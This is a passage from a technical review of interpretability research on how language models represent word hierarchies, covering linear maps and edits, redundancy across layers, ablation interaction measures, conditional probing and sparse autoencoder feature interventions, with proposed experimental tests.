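The maps were tested on branches absent from training, so location maps trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania had to work for Asia and Africa. This is a demanding test, though the method still receives the hidden states of the parents in the new branches.

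Sakata and colleagues compared the maps with two simpler methods. One averages the hidden states of a parent's children and uses the result as the parent's direction. The other is a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places its boundaries as far as possible from the examples on either side. An SVM can't predict labels it has never seen, so they gave it some of the test data for training, which works in its favour. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, from the paper's appendix, which differ slightly from those in its main text:

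| Hierarchy | Accuracy: averaging / SVM / map | Causality: averaging / SVM / map |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.40 / 0.54 / 0.68 | 0.42 / 0.58 / 0.68 |
| Research topics | 0.27 / 0.32 / 0.52 | 0.05 / 0.20 / 0.33 |
| People | 0.53 / 0.64 / 0.89 | 0.10 / 0.32 / 0.64 |
| Organisations | 0.36 / 0.71 / 0.93 | 0.07 / 0.35 / 0.57 |
| Organisms | 0.42 / 0.54 / 0.72 | 0.18 / 0.28 / 0.57 |

Causality is again measured as the share of edits that succeed. To move Paris from France to Germany, the researchers subtract the France direction from the hidden state at "Paris" and add the Germany direction. The edit succeeds if the model then gives Germany a higher probability than France, even if a third answer is more probable than both.

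The maps did best on both measures in every hierarchy. The scores are harder to compare between hierarchies because they are averages over levels with different numbers of possible parents.

Causality also depends heavily on the prompt. The figures above come from prompts that list the possible answers. With plain sentences such as "Cairo is part of", the maps' causality in Llama 3.1 8B rose to between 0.57 and 0.92. Simple averaging improved even more in some hierarchies, from 0.10 to 0.70 in the people hierarchy, so the maps' advantage shrank.

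The prompt may also explain an odd result for Qwen3 14B, the largest model. On organism examples that all four models knew, edits succeeded only 12% of the time in Qwen3 14B, compared with 65% in Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations behind Qwen3 14B's predictions may not be linear. But on the model's own set of organisms, switching to plain sentences raised causality from 0.12 to 0.47, so the prompt format accounts for at least some of the shortfall.

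Both kinds of prompt show five solved examples before the new child, so the hidden state at "Cairo" can already reflect that the task is to name a country and not a continent. In "A beagle is a kind of", the request comes after "beagle", so the hidden state at that word can't reflect it. A map that works after five examples might do worse without them.

### The chosen layers and the edit at every layer

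Sakata and colleagues tried various layers and ranks (the number of components kept in W⁺) and used the combination with the best average of accuracy and causality:

| Model | Layers | Child's layer | Parent's layer | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 12 | 15 | 128 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 12 | 21 | 160 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 20 | 27 | 192 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 25 | 28 | 256 |

The child's layer lies at a depth of about 0.38 to 0.63, within the range where LREs and probes for facts also did well. But each model has a single setting for all hierarchies and levels. It shows where the method worked best overall and would hide any difference in depth between, say, countries and continents.

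The edits can't locate the information either, because Sakata and colleagues applied them at every layer at once. At each layer l, they changed the hidden state at the child's last token to

h⁽ˡ⁾ + β‖h⁽ˡ⁾‖(v_new − v_old)

where β sets the strength and ‖h⁽ˡ⁾‖, the length of the hidden state, keeps the push in proportion as hidden states grow. In Llama 3.1 8B, this amounts to 32 edits for one answer. Any one of them, or several together, may have changed the prediction.

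Editing every layer also does not show whether one layer adds the category or several do. If the MLPs in layers 5, 9 and 14 each add "Egypt" to the state at "Cairo", an edit at every layer counteracts all three additions and can succeed, just as it could if only layer 5 had added "Egypt". To learn which layers matter, the researchers would have to edit one layer at a time and compare the success rates.

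### Separate subspaces with a similar shape

Accuracy and causality peaked when the inverse maps kept about 150 to 250 components, in models whose hidden states have roughly 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions. Sakata and colleagues conclude that models represent hierarchies in a fairly low-dimensional subspace. The peak is only a rough guide to the subspace's size, because the best number of components also depends on how well eight examples can determine a map.

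The subspaces differ between hierarchies. When Sakata and colleagues trained maps on one hierarchy and used them on another, accuracy often stayed fairly high, but causality dropped sharply, and for some pairs the edits almost never worked. They also found that the directions the maps use on the child's side consistently overlapped less between hierarchies than within one. Their overlap score is 1 for identical subspaces and would be about 0.04 for two random 160-dimensional subspaces of Llama 3.1 8B. This fits Proietti and Lenci's finding that meronymy has a direction only within certain categories.

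Within their separate subspaces, the hierarchies have similar shapes. In plots of the location directions, African and Asian places each formed a cluster, and the levels of the hierarchy separated within each cluster. Sakata and colleagues measured the similarity using persistent homology, which places a growing ball around every point and records the radius at which clusters merge and loops appear or close. The method doesn't require matching individual points, so it can compare a hierarchy of animals with one of companies. The average distance between the records of two hierarchies was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between those of a hierarchy and of nouns drawn from ordinary text, such as film reviews.

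The comparison is flawed, though, because the hierarchy points had all gone through a low-rank map, averaging and scaling to length 1, while the nouns' hidden states came directly from the model. Those steps could make any two sets of points look alike. A fairer baseline would put nouns with random parents through the same steps.

Limisiewicz and Mareček needed only about twenty dimensions for BERT, far fewer than the 160 for Llama. As Cao and colleagues describe it, Limisiewicz and Mareček's probe first rotates the hidden states, which changes the axes but no lengths or angles, and then rescales each axis. It predicted both the distance between two words and each word's depth in WordNet. In the tree of organisms above, "bird" has depth 2 and is two steps from "fish" and four from "flower". The difference in dimensions doesn't show that Llama's layout is more complicated, because Sakata and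 colleagues' maps had to pick out individual parents, such as one country among many, whereas depth and distance describe only a word's position in the tree.

### Do broad classes appear before narrow ones?

There is little evidence on whether a model recognises a beagle first as an animal and only some layers later as a dog, though that order would be natural. Park and colleagues studied the output vectors, Nava and Wyart's order concerns components, and Sakata and colleagues used one layer for all levels. The errors that Sakata and colleagues list don't favour either order, because they occur at both narrower and broader levels. Their maps for Llama 3.1 8B placed the Chinese city of Leping in India but got Eastern Asia and Asia right at the next two levels. The maps correctly classed the dolphin as a cetacean but then put it among the fish.

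A probing study could easily find that broad classes become decodable in earlier layers than narrow ones, even if the model doesn't compute them in that order. A probe that can identify dogs, cats and every other kind of animal has most of the information needed to identify animals, so the broad class should rarely become decodable much later than the narrow ones. Broad splits also account for more of the variation between word vectors, as in the tree of organisms, so a probe can detect them through more noise. A broad class also has more members to train the probe on.

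A fair test would use the same words for broad and narrow categories, with equal numbers of classes and training examples, and would hold out whole branches. It could compare "animal or plant" with "dog or cat" at every layer of one model. Like any comparison of depths, it should also use more than one scaling. Single-token words may show no order if their embeddings already separate both broad and narrow classes, as they do in Gemma 2B. Names such as "Babe Ruth" are more promising because the model has to combine several tokens before it can classify the name as a baseball player's, or even as a person's.

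## What would redundancy across layers be, and what would show it?

Suppose a researcher deletes everything that layer 5 adds to the vector at "beagle", and the model still completes "A beagle is a kind of" with "dog". Layer 5 may never have supplied the category, another layer may supply it as well, or another layer may supply it only when layer 5 does not. Papers call several such cases "redundant", and a test that detects one can easily miss another.

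### Four ways to spread a fact over layers

The simplest arrangement is persistence. For example, only the MLP in layer 5 adds the category "dog" to the residual stream at the token "beagle", and the stream carries it to every later layer. Deleting that MLP's contribution removes the category from all of those layers.

In repeated writing, the MLPs in layers 5, 9 and 14 each write "dog", so deleting one contribution leaves two. In backup, layer 9 writes little or nothing about dogs when layer 5 writes "dog", but writes "dog" when layer 5's contribution is missing.

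Joint encoding divides the information between layers. Layer 5 might write that a beagle is a canine, which leaves dogs, wolves and foxes, and layer 9 might write that it is a domestic animal, which leaves dogs, cats and cows. Combining the two identifies the beagle as a dog, which neither layer does alone.

For someone editing the model, only repeated writing and backup count as redundancy, because the fact can survive the loss of a layer that supplied it only in those two cases. With joint encoding, the fact depends on every layer involved. Yet "distributed across layers" could fairly describe both repeated writing and joint encoding.

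*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) draws similar distinctions using logic gates. A component fed by an OR gate works if at least one of its inputs does, and one fed by an AND gate works only if all of them do. With an ADDER gate, each input adds to the component's effect. In the paper's experiments, OR gates typically linked backup paths for the same function. Repeated writing acts as an ADDER because contributions to the residual stream add up. Whether it also acts as an OR gate depends on how much of the sum is needed to produce the answer.

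Redundancy can also occur within a single layer. Suppose layer 5 writes the category along two directions, and a probe can read it from either. Switching off one direction leaves the category readable, but deleting the layer's contribution removes both. If three layers instead all write "dog" along the same direction, deleting that direction from the final hidden state destroys the category, even though removing any one of the layers would not. Diera and Scherp's claim about hypernymy rests on switching off features of a hidden state, so it concerns a different kind of redundancy than redundancy across layers.

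### What persistence does to a probe

Let c be a direction of length 1 that stands for "dog", and suppose that layer 5 writes 3 units along it. Because the stream is a running sum, the amount along c after a later layer n is

c · hₙ = c · h₄ + 3 + c · (contributions of layers 6 to n)

If the vector at "beagle" has nothing along c until layer 5 adds 3, and later layers write only in directions perpendicular to c, the amount along c is still 3 after layer 32. For a word that doesn't denote a dog, it is 0 throughout. A probe that labels a word as a dog when the amount is above 1.5 therefore succeeds at all 28 layers from 5 to 32, although the last 27 added nothing along c.

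Real layers disturb the residual stream more than this. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine between different layers' total contributions (attention plus MLP), averaged over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), adjacent layers partly cancelled each other, with a mean cosine of about −0.2. Layers further apart mostly wrote in perpendicular or similar directions. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern.

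If two adjacent contributions are equally long, a cosine of −0.2 means that the later one cancels a fifth of the earlier one. Patrawala and colleagues found that this cancellation was selective, which is a bigger complication than a uniform loss would be. They approximated the next layer's response as linear and looked at the fifty directions in which the earlier layer had written most strongly. Where adjacent layers clearly cancelled, the responses clustered near −1, where the next layer removed everything the earlier one had written in that direction, and near +0.5, where it added half as much again. So after layer 6, layer 5's 3 units of "dog" might become 0 or 4.5, or stay at 3.

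One possible explanation is that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context. For example, in "Darwin boarded the Beagle", one layer might write both "dog" and "ship" at the last word, and the next might remove "dog". Patrawala and colleagues suggest such a process but did not test it explicitly. They did show that the cancellation is a response to the earlier layer. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer sometimes wrote in the same direction as the missing vector, especially early in the model. This resembles backup, though they warn that such extreme edits put the model in states it never enters in normal use.

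Ordinary words seem to undergo fewer cancellations than punctuation and numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, "sustainability" averaged 7.6 clear cancellations across the 31 pairs of adjacent layers, while a line break averaged 12.4. Category information at nouns may therefore persist better than the overall average suggests, but these counts don't measure what happens along any particular category direction. That requires measuring how much each layer adds or removes along that direction. Results from GPT-2 are also weak evidence about persistence in Llama, because only Llama shows the cancellation.

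### Similar layers are not redundant layers

In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020), Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues treated high similarity between layers as a sign of redundancy. They measured similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two layers arrange the same set of words. In BERT and XLNet, adjacent layers were very similar, except for the last pair.

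The residual stream makes high similarity between adjacent layers likely, whatever the layers do. If a layer adds a vector perpendicular to the hidden state and a fifth as long, the states before and after have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Yet that vector could be the model's only source of the category "dog". CKA compares whole sets of words rather than single vectors, but it can also stay high when a layer adds a small but essential piece of information.

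Dalvi and colleagues also studied redundancy for particular tasks, calling a layer redundant if a linear probe on it reached at least 99% of the score of a probe on all layers together. Up to 11 layers of BERT qualified for tasks such as part-of-speech tagging, but none did for one task of judging whether a sentence follows from another. This test is useful for someone who wants to save computing time by running only the first few layers. But in the example of persistence above, 28 layers would qualify because of one contribution. Dalvi and colleagues note that layers can pass the test without being identical or representing the knowledge in the same way.

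The same problem affects their comparison of single coordinates, which they call neurons. In about 95% of the groups of highly correlated neurons, the neurons came from the same layer or adjacent ones. Some of this correlation must come from the residual stream, since each coordinate of the state after layer 6 equals the same coordinate after layer 5 plus what layer 6 adds.

Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, tested whether similar representations can replace each other. Their 781-million-parameter model has four parallel residual streams instead of one. They removed two streams at a layer, restored one, and measured how much of the damage to the model's predictions this repaired. Streams 1 and 3 had similar representations, but restoring stream 3 alone repaired 82% of the damage on average, while restoring stream 1 alone repaired 67%. The experiment compares streams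 rather than layers, but the method would also work for the contributions of two layers.

### What a later layer adds

Layer 16 can contain information about a relation that layer 10 lacks even when probes on the two layers are equally accurate. Suppose each probe gets 70 of 100 pairs right. The layer 16 probe may get 15 pairs right that the layer 10 probe misses, and miss 15 others that the layer 10 probe gets right. Subtracting one accuracy from the other would give zero and hide this difference.

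Conditional probing, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed, avoids this problem by giving the second probe both layers. With B for the earlier state and h for the later one, the measure is

Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

where Perf is the probe's performance, the square brackets join two vectors end to end, and 0 is a vector of zeros that fills the missing place. In the example, a probe with both layers could get 85 pairs right, so the later layer adds 15. The later layer loses nothing for lacking what the earlier one already provides. If performance is measured by how well the probe predicts the labels' probabilities, the result is in bits of usable information, meaning information that this kind of probe can extract.

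Hewitt and colleagues used the embeddings as the baseline. In ELMo, subtracting the baseline left 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information in the first layer above the embeddings and 0.16 in the second. The conditional measure gave 0.22 and 0.20, so much of the apparent decline came from information already in the embeddings. In the 12-layer RoBERTa, part-of-speech information absent from the embeddings lasted into the deeper layers, and only the information already in the embeddings declined. Conditioning made no difference for named entities and sentiment.

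The measure gives only limited evidence of redundancy. If layer 16 adds no usable information about a category beyond what is in layer 10, that information may have persisted from layer 10, or the layers in between may have written it again. A gain shows that new usable information has appeared, but not which layer supplied it or how.

Partial information decomposition offers a more precise vocabulary. According to *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), Williams and Beer first proposed it in 2010. It divides the information that two sources X and Y provide about a target A into four parts, none of them negative. In the notation of *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026), the total is

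I(A; X, Y) = Red(A: X, Y) + Uni(A: X|Y) + Uni(A: Y|X) + Syn(A: X, Y)

Redundant information (Red) is available from either source, unique information (Uni) from only one, and synergistic information (Syn) only from both together. Suppose the target is whether two words belong together, and the four pairs of "beagle" or "oak" with "dog" or "tree" are equally common. If X contains only the first word's category and Y only the second's, neither alone gives any information about the target, but together they determine it, so the one bit of information is entirely synergistic. If X and Y each contained the answer, that bit would be redundant. Conditional on X, the information Y gives about the target is Y's unique information plus the synergy, so a conditional measure can't separate the two.

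The decomposition has a serious defect when applied to whole layers. The model computes layer 16's hidden states from the full set of layer 10's, so the later states can't provide any unique or synergistic information. Everything they contain about the category counts as redundant, whether it persisted or several layers wrote it again. Usable information avoids this result because it accounts for how hard the information is to extract.

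The published applications address other questions. *Skip-It?* (2025) treats a layer in a vision-language model as redundant, and so a candidate for skipping, if it has little unique information beyond the previous layer. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) applies a related decomposition to attention heads and finds mostly synergy in the middle layers and mostly redundancy in the early and late ones. It measures the heads' general activity on varied prompts, so the redundancy it finds in late layers may have nothing to do with how the model encodes categories, such as beagles being dogs.

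### Three writers where one would do

Removing contributions gives more direct evidence, but the result depends on what counts as a loss. Suppose "cat", the closest rival to "dog", has a score of 1, and the model answers "dog" whenever the amount along c is greater than that. The margin is the amount along c minus 1. One model has a single layer that writes 3 units along c, and another has three layers that write 3 units each.

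| Writers removed | Single writer: margin | Single writer: answer | Three writers: margin | Three writers: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | dog | 8 | dog |
| One | −1 | cat | 5 | dog |
| Two | | | 2 | dog |
| Three | | | −1 | cat |

If only one layer writes the answer, removing that layer destroys it. If three layers write it, removing any two leaves accuracy intact, although each removal lowers the margin by 3. A researcher who measured only accuracy would conclude that each of the three layers is unimportant, but measuring the margin would show that they matter equally.

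*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) reports a real case of this kind in models that process images as well as text. The study removed a group of 21 attention heads from Qwen-VL 7B that promote an answer based on general knowledge over one based on the image. In 85.5% of the examples where removing the whole group changed the answer, removing any one head alone did not, although single removals still lowered the margin by 0.2 to 1.7 points.

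### Comparing joint and single losses

To test whether two layers can replace each other, one compares the loss from removing both with the losses from removing each. If D is the loss from a removal, the interaction is

D(A and B) − D(A) − D(B)

Suppose removing layer A or layer B alone worsens performance by 0.2, and removing both worsens it by 3.0. The interaction is 3.0 − 0.2 − 0.2 = +2.6. Removing A worsens performance by only 0.2 while B is in place, but by 2.8 once B is gone. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) and *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) both use this formula and extend it to larger groups of components.

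With two layers and writes of 3 units, the four arrangements give these losses in margin:

| Arrangement | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence: A writes, B adds nothing | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Repeated writing: both write | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Backup: B writes only if A has not | 0 | 0 | 3 | +3 |
| Joint encoding: a later layer writes only if both A and B have supplied their part | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |

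When measured on margins, the interaction detects backup but not repeated writing. It is zero for the three writers too, because their contributions add up and the score depends on the sum. Vaidyanathan and colleagues similarly prove that the interaction between one component and everything that bypasses it is zero if the rest of the model responds to the two additively. In real models, normalisation and later MLPs make the response less additive, so a moderate interaction isn't necessarily evidence of backup.

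If D measures accuracy, with 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, the interaction can change sign with the rival answer's score, even when the layers do exactly the same thing. Suppose two layers each write 3 units toward the correct answer. If the rival, "cat", scores 1, removing one layer leaves the answer correct and removing both makes it wrong, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1, as for backup. If "cat" scores 5, removing either layer or both makes the answer wrong, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, as for joint encoding. With three such layers and "cat" at 1, removing any two leaves the answer correct, so a test of pairs on accuracy would miss the redundancy.

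Measuring the shift in the model's output probabilities distorts the result in a different way. Peng and colleagues used the KL divergence, which for small changes grows with the square of the change in the scores. Suppose two streams push the scores equally far in the same direction and their effects simply add. If removing one produces a divergence of 1, removing both produces 4, so the interaction is +2 without any backup. Restoring either stream then repairs 75% of the damage. For streams 0 and 2, the pair that Peng and colleagues regard as redundant, the figures were 81% and 75%. The square rule is only approximate for removals as large as theirs, but these figures are close to what simple addition would produce.

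Authors also disagree about what the sign of the interaction means. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) calls a joint loss greater than the sum of the single losses the signature of redundancy. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which studies a transformer that classifies particle jets, uses "redundancy" for a joint loss smaller than the sum. In its clearest pair of heads, the single losses total 2.24 and the joint loss is 0.73. At least one of the single losses must then be 1.12 or more, so removing the second head repaired some of the damage from removing the first. If the two heads could replace each other, removing the second would add to the damage. A negative interaction, where the joint loss is smaller than the sum, more often suggests that one component depends on the other, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues found for heads in GPT-2 that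 pass information along a chain.

### A test for one relation in one model

Only a combination of measurements can distinguish the four arrangements. For category membership in Llama 3.1 8B, a test could use prompts such as "A beagle is a kind of" and proceed as follows.

1. Control the probe. Hold out whole words, include mismatched pairs such as "beagle, furniture", and repeat the depth curve with another template and another scaling. Otherwise the later steps may follow the wrong signal through the model.

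2. Probe each layer's contribution as well as the stream, and measure how much it adds or removes along the category direction. Under persistence, one contribution should stand out. Under repeated writing, several should. An MLP may also amplify a category that it receives, however. If layer 5 writes 3 units and layer 6 responds by adding 1.5, both contributions contain the category, but removing layer 5 removes all 4.5 units.

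3. Transfer probes between layers. A probe from layer 8 should still work at layer 20 if the category has persisted unchanged, allowing for differences in scale. If it fails but a newly trained probe succeeds, some layer has changed the form of the information. Success at layer 20 does not rule out repeated writing, because later layers may write along the same direction.

4. Erase the category at one layer and look for its return. Concept erasure edits the hidden states so that no linear probe can recover a chosen property. After erasing the category at layer 8, train new probes on layers 9 to 32. Under persistence alone, they should all fail. If some succeed, compare the later contributions with those of a normal run. Contributions of the same size suggest repeated writing, and larger ones suggest backup. Erase at every token, since attention could otherwise copy "dog" to "of" from a position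 that still contains it. A nonlinear trace of the category may also survive the erasure, and a later MLP may turn it back into a linear one.

5. Remove contributions from sets of layers. Llama's 32 layers form 496 pairs and 4,960 triples, so testing every set soon becomes impractical. Gong and colleagues offer a shortcut, which is to remove the suspected main writers and then measure how much more each remaining component matters than before. They prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component until the main writers are gone. Discarding every component with a small effect of its own would therefore discard the backups as well.

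6. Restore contributions as well as removing them. Chen and colleagues show that removals from a normal run can miss branches of an OR gate, while restorations to a damaged run can miss branches of an AND gate. With three writers, removing one never changes the answer, but restoring any one of them to a run without all three brings "dog" back. The two procedures can differ a great deal in practice. In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), their effects for the same components differed by 0.22 to 0.85 over five examples, where 1 is full recovery.

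7. Measure the model's own answer and not just a probe's output. Record the margin between "dog" and its rivals, and report accuracy alongside it.

8. Compare with random and partial removals. Deleting a random direction of the same size shows how much damage any edit would do. Gong and colleagues used a stricter control, searching 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that best matched the real set in depth and in the damage they caused. They also repeated the removals with the normalisation factors held at their original values, so that mere rescaling could not pass for backup. Partial removals help as well. With a single writer of 3 units, the margin should fall steadily and reach zero when two thirds of the contribution is gone. If a backup starts to write at some point, the margin should level off or rise again.

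The following outcomes would support or count against each arrangement, provided the controls show no comparable effect:

| Arrangement | Supporting results | Results against it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | One contribution stands out. Its probe works at later layers. The category stays missing after erasure. | The category returns after erasure, or later layers cancel it. |
| Repeated writing | Several contributions contain the category and keep their size when others are missing. Each removal lowers the margin. | The later contributions vanish along with the first. |
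| Backup | A contribution grows once another is missing. The joint loss in margin far exceeds the sum. Holding the growing contribution at its normal value makes the answer worse. | The same contribution grows after unrelated removals, or the interaction appears only on accuracy. |
| Joint encoding | Removing any one of the layers destroys the answer. Only restoring them all brings it back. | One layer alone brings the answer back. |
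| Redundancy within one layer | Removing one feature costs little, but removing the layer's whole contribution costs a lot. | The answer survives the loss of the whole contribution. |

Results may fall between the rows. Suppose layer 5 writes 3 units and layer 9 writes 1, but layer 9 writes 3 when layer 5 is missing. Removing either layer alone then lowers the total by 1, and removing both lowers it by 4. The interaction of +2 reflects some repeated writing and some backup, and we can tell how much of each only by measuring what layer 9 writes with and without layer 5.

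The result may also hold for only one training run or one kind of input. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort numbers, varying only their initial weights. All sorted perfectly at the length they were trained on. Removing the second attention layer did not reduce accuracy in some models, but in others it reduced accuracy on whole sequences to about zero. Even in most of the models that needed the second layer, the first was enough whenever the next number was exactly one higher. A test of category membership should therefore cover several models and report common and rare words separately, because a model might have several sources for "dog" and only one for "mustelid".

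## Do sparse features show that a relation is encoded redundantly?

Diera and Scherp conclude that language models encode hypernymy redundantly and hyponymy compactly. This is one of the few published claims that a relation between words is encoded redundantly. They used sparse autoencoders to split hidden states into thousands of features, then switched groups of features on and off and observed the effect on a probe.

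### How a sparse autoencoder splits a hidden state

According to a widely held theory, a model has directions for many more concepts than its hidden states have coordinates, so the directions must overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover the separate directions. Given a hidden state a, it computes a list of feature activations f and uses them to build a reconstruction â. In the notation of Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*,

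f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ typically sets negative values to zero, so each feature is either off or active with some positive strength. Each feature's direction is one column of W_dec. The reconstruction is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength, plus a constant.

In the classic version, training adjusts the weights to minimise

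‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

over hidden states from ordinary text. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second penalises activity. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. Researchers usually hold each feature's direction to length 1, because otherwise training could evade the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. TopK SAEs have no such penalty and simply keep the k strongest features for each hidden state.

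The researcher also chooses the dictionary's size, or number of features. Diera and Scherp used ready-made SAEs with 32,768 features, which is eight per hidden-state coordinate in Llama 3.1 8B.

Nothing in this training refers to hypernymy, so researchers have to find the relevant features afterwards. Diera and Scherp trained a linear probe on the features, averaged over each sentence, and ranked the features for each relation by the absolute value of their probe weights. They capped the selection at 1% of the dictionary, or 327 features. They then tried smaller feature counts from a fixed list and chose the smallest count that gave at least 90% of the effect of all 327 on the training data. This was 256 features for Llama and 296 for Pythia-70M and GPT-2.

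### Injecting and removing 256 features

Diera and Scherp tested sufficiency by injecting a relation's top features into unrelated pairs, such as "dog" and "table", and measuring how far the probe moved towards the relation. They tested necessity by setting the same features to zero in pairs that do have the relation. Both tests use the margin between the probe's score for the target relation and its highest score for the other three relations, excluding the "unrelated" class.

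They also counted changes of label. For sufficiency, this is the rise in the share of unrelated pairs that the probe assigns to the target when it has to choose one of the four relations. For necessity, it is the drop rate, the share of all the relation's pairs that had the correct label before the removal and lost it afterwards. These are the results for Llama, with margins in standardised units:

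| Relation | Injection: margin | Injection: share labelled as target | Removal: margin | Removal: drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | +3.07 | +0.69 | −0.18 | 0.35 |
| Hyponymy | +2.97 | +0.75 | −0.94 | 0.41 |
| Synonymy | +2.14 | +0.66 | −0.35 | 0.24 |
| Antonymy | +1.88 | +0.79 | −0.49 | 0.62 |

Injecting features moves the margin about equally far for hypernymy and hyponymy, but removing them moves it five times as far for hyponymy. Diera and Scherp infer that many features encode hypernymy redundantly, so it survives the removal of 256 of them, while hyponymy depends on a small set. They see the same asymmetry in their word-order test, where accuracy fell much more for hyponymy.

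The effects were weak in the smaller models. On GPT-2, injection raised the share labelled as the target by at most 0.09, and no drop rate exceeded 0.14. Pythia's effects were somewhat larger but unstable. Still, removal hurt hyponymy more than hypernymy in all three models, on both measures, which is some reason to think the asymmetry is real. Its cause is unclear, since all three experiments used the same word pairs, templates and type of probe.

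Diera and Scherp repeated each intervention with the same number of randomly chosen features as a control, and the effects were less than a tenth as large. The effect of intervening on 256 features therefore depends on which ones are chosen. But this control is easy to pass, because few features are active on any one sentence, so a random set consists mostly of features that were already off. A harder control would use random features that are as strongly active as the original ones.

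### What a linear probe can reveal about redundancy

The probe's margin is a sum, and this limits what removal can show. Let dᵢ be feature i's weight for hypernymy minus its weight for the strongest rival. The margin is then a constant plus the sum of dᵢfᵢ over all features. As long as the strongest rival stays the same, zeroing a set S of features changes the margin by

−Σ dᵢfᵢ, summed over the features in S

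Features outside S don't appear in this formula. Their contributions stay the same, so they can't compensate for the removed features. A small shift therefore means that the removed features added little to the margin in total.

That total can be small even if the individual features matter a lot. If three of the removed features contribute +2.0, +0.8 and −2.6 to the margin of a hypernym pair, zeroing all three lowers the margin by only 0.2. Ranking features by absolute weight makes such mixtures likely, because it selects both features that count for hypernymy and features that count against it.

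The result also depends on how the probe spreads its weights. Suppose ten features are always active together, at strength 1, on hypernym pairs. A probe can give one of them a weight of 10 and the rest 0, or give each a weight of 1, and its score will be the same on every input. Removing the top-ranked feature eliminates the whole score in the first case and a tenth of it in the second, although neither the model nor the SAE has changed. A training penalty on squared weights favours the even spread, because the squares of ten weights of 1 add up to 10, while the square of a single weight of 10 is 100.

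The contrast between high sufficiency and low necessity doesn't point to redundancy either. With a linear probe, adding a set of activations and removing the same set shift the target's score by equal amounts in opposite directions. Yet hypernymy's margin rose by 3.07 with injection and fell by only 0.18 with removal. The two tests used different inputs, which probably explains much of the difference. In unrelated pairs, the injection may have replaced activations that counted strongly against hypernymy, or inserted larger values than hypernym pairs normally have. The strongest rival relation may also have changed.

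Injection worked for every relation. An unrelated pair has to be assigned to one of the four relations, so at any given layer the four shares before injection add up to 1. They therefore average 0.25, and the average rise can't exceed 0.75. The four published rises average 0.72. If they all come from the same layer, injection succeeded almost every time, and the relations hardly differ in sufficiency.

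The drop rate is a better guide to redundancy, because a pair keeps its label only if the remaining features are enough to predict it. The rates for hypernymy (0.35) and hyponymy (0.41) are close. With 200 test pairs per relation, sampling error alone could produce a difference of 0.06. The drop rate also can't exceed the probe's initial accuracy, which is higher for hyponymy. Dividing by the best-layer accuracies from the main probing experiment (0.75 and 0.84) gives about 47% for hypernymy and 49% for hyponymy. This is only a rough correction, since those accuracies come from a different probe, but it removes most of the gap. Synonymy has the lowest drop rate, so by this measure the evidence for redundancy is stronger for synonymy than for hypernymy.

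Changing the wording changed the drop rate by more than the 0.06 difference between hypernymy and hyponymy. When Diera and Scherp used a template not used in training, the average drop rate across the four relations rose from 0.40 to 0.56. When they used the word pair alone, it was 0.53.

They limit their claims to the probe and warn that such interventions can exaggerate causal effects when features interact nonlinearly. Each result also comes from a single layer, the one with the largest effect. The experiment could therefore show, at most, redundancy among that layer's features, and one MLP may have written all of them at once.

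A more direct test of redundancy within the layer is to delete the 256 features and train a new probe on the other 32,512. If the new probe recovered hypernymy but not hyponymy, the remaining features would contain enough information for the first relation but not the second, regardless of how the original probe had spread its weights.

### When the model's own output is the measure

Another way to test features is to remove them and measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) does this for groups of features that stand for a concept, such as China, or a relation, such as "capital city" or "currency".

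In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed features one at a time. They chose features that respond to a single word, so there was no doubt about what each one stood for. In 31 of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, removing a feature lowered the model's score for that word significantly more than removing a control feature of similar strength did.

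They then asked how much of the word was left. Directly after the removal, they converted the hidden state at that layer into a ranking of the vocabulary and checked whether the word's average rank had stayed within twice its earlier value. It had for this share of features:

| Model | SAE family | Share of features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | GemmaScope | 70.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 68.0% |
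| Gemma 3 1B | GemmaScope | 90.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 68.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LlamaScope | 97.7% |

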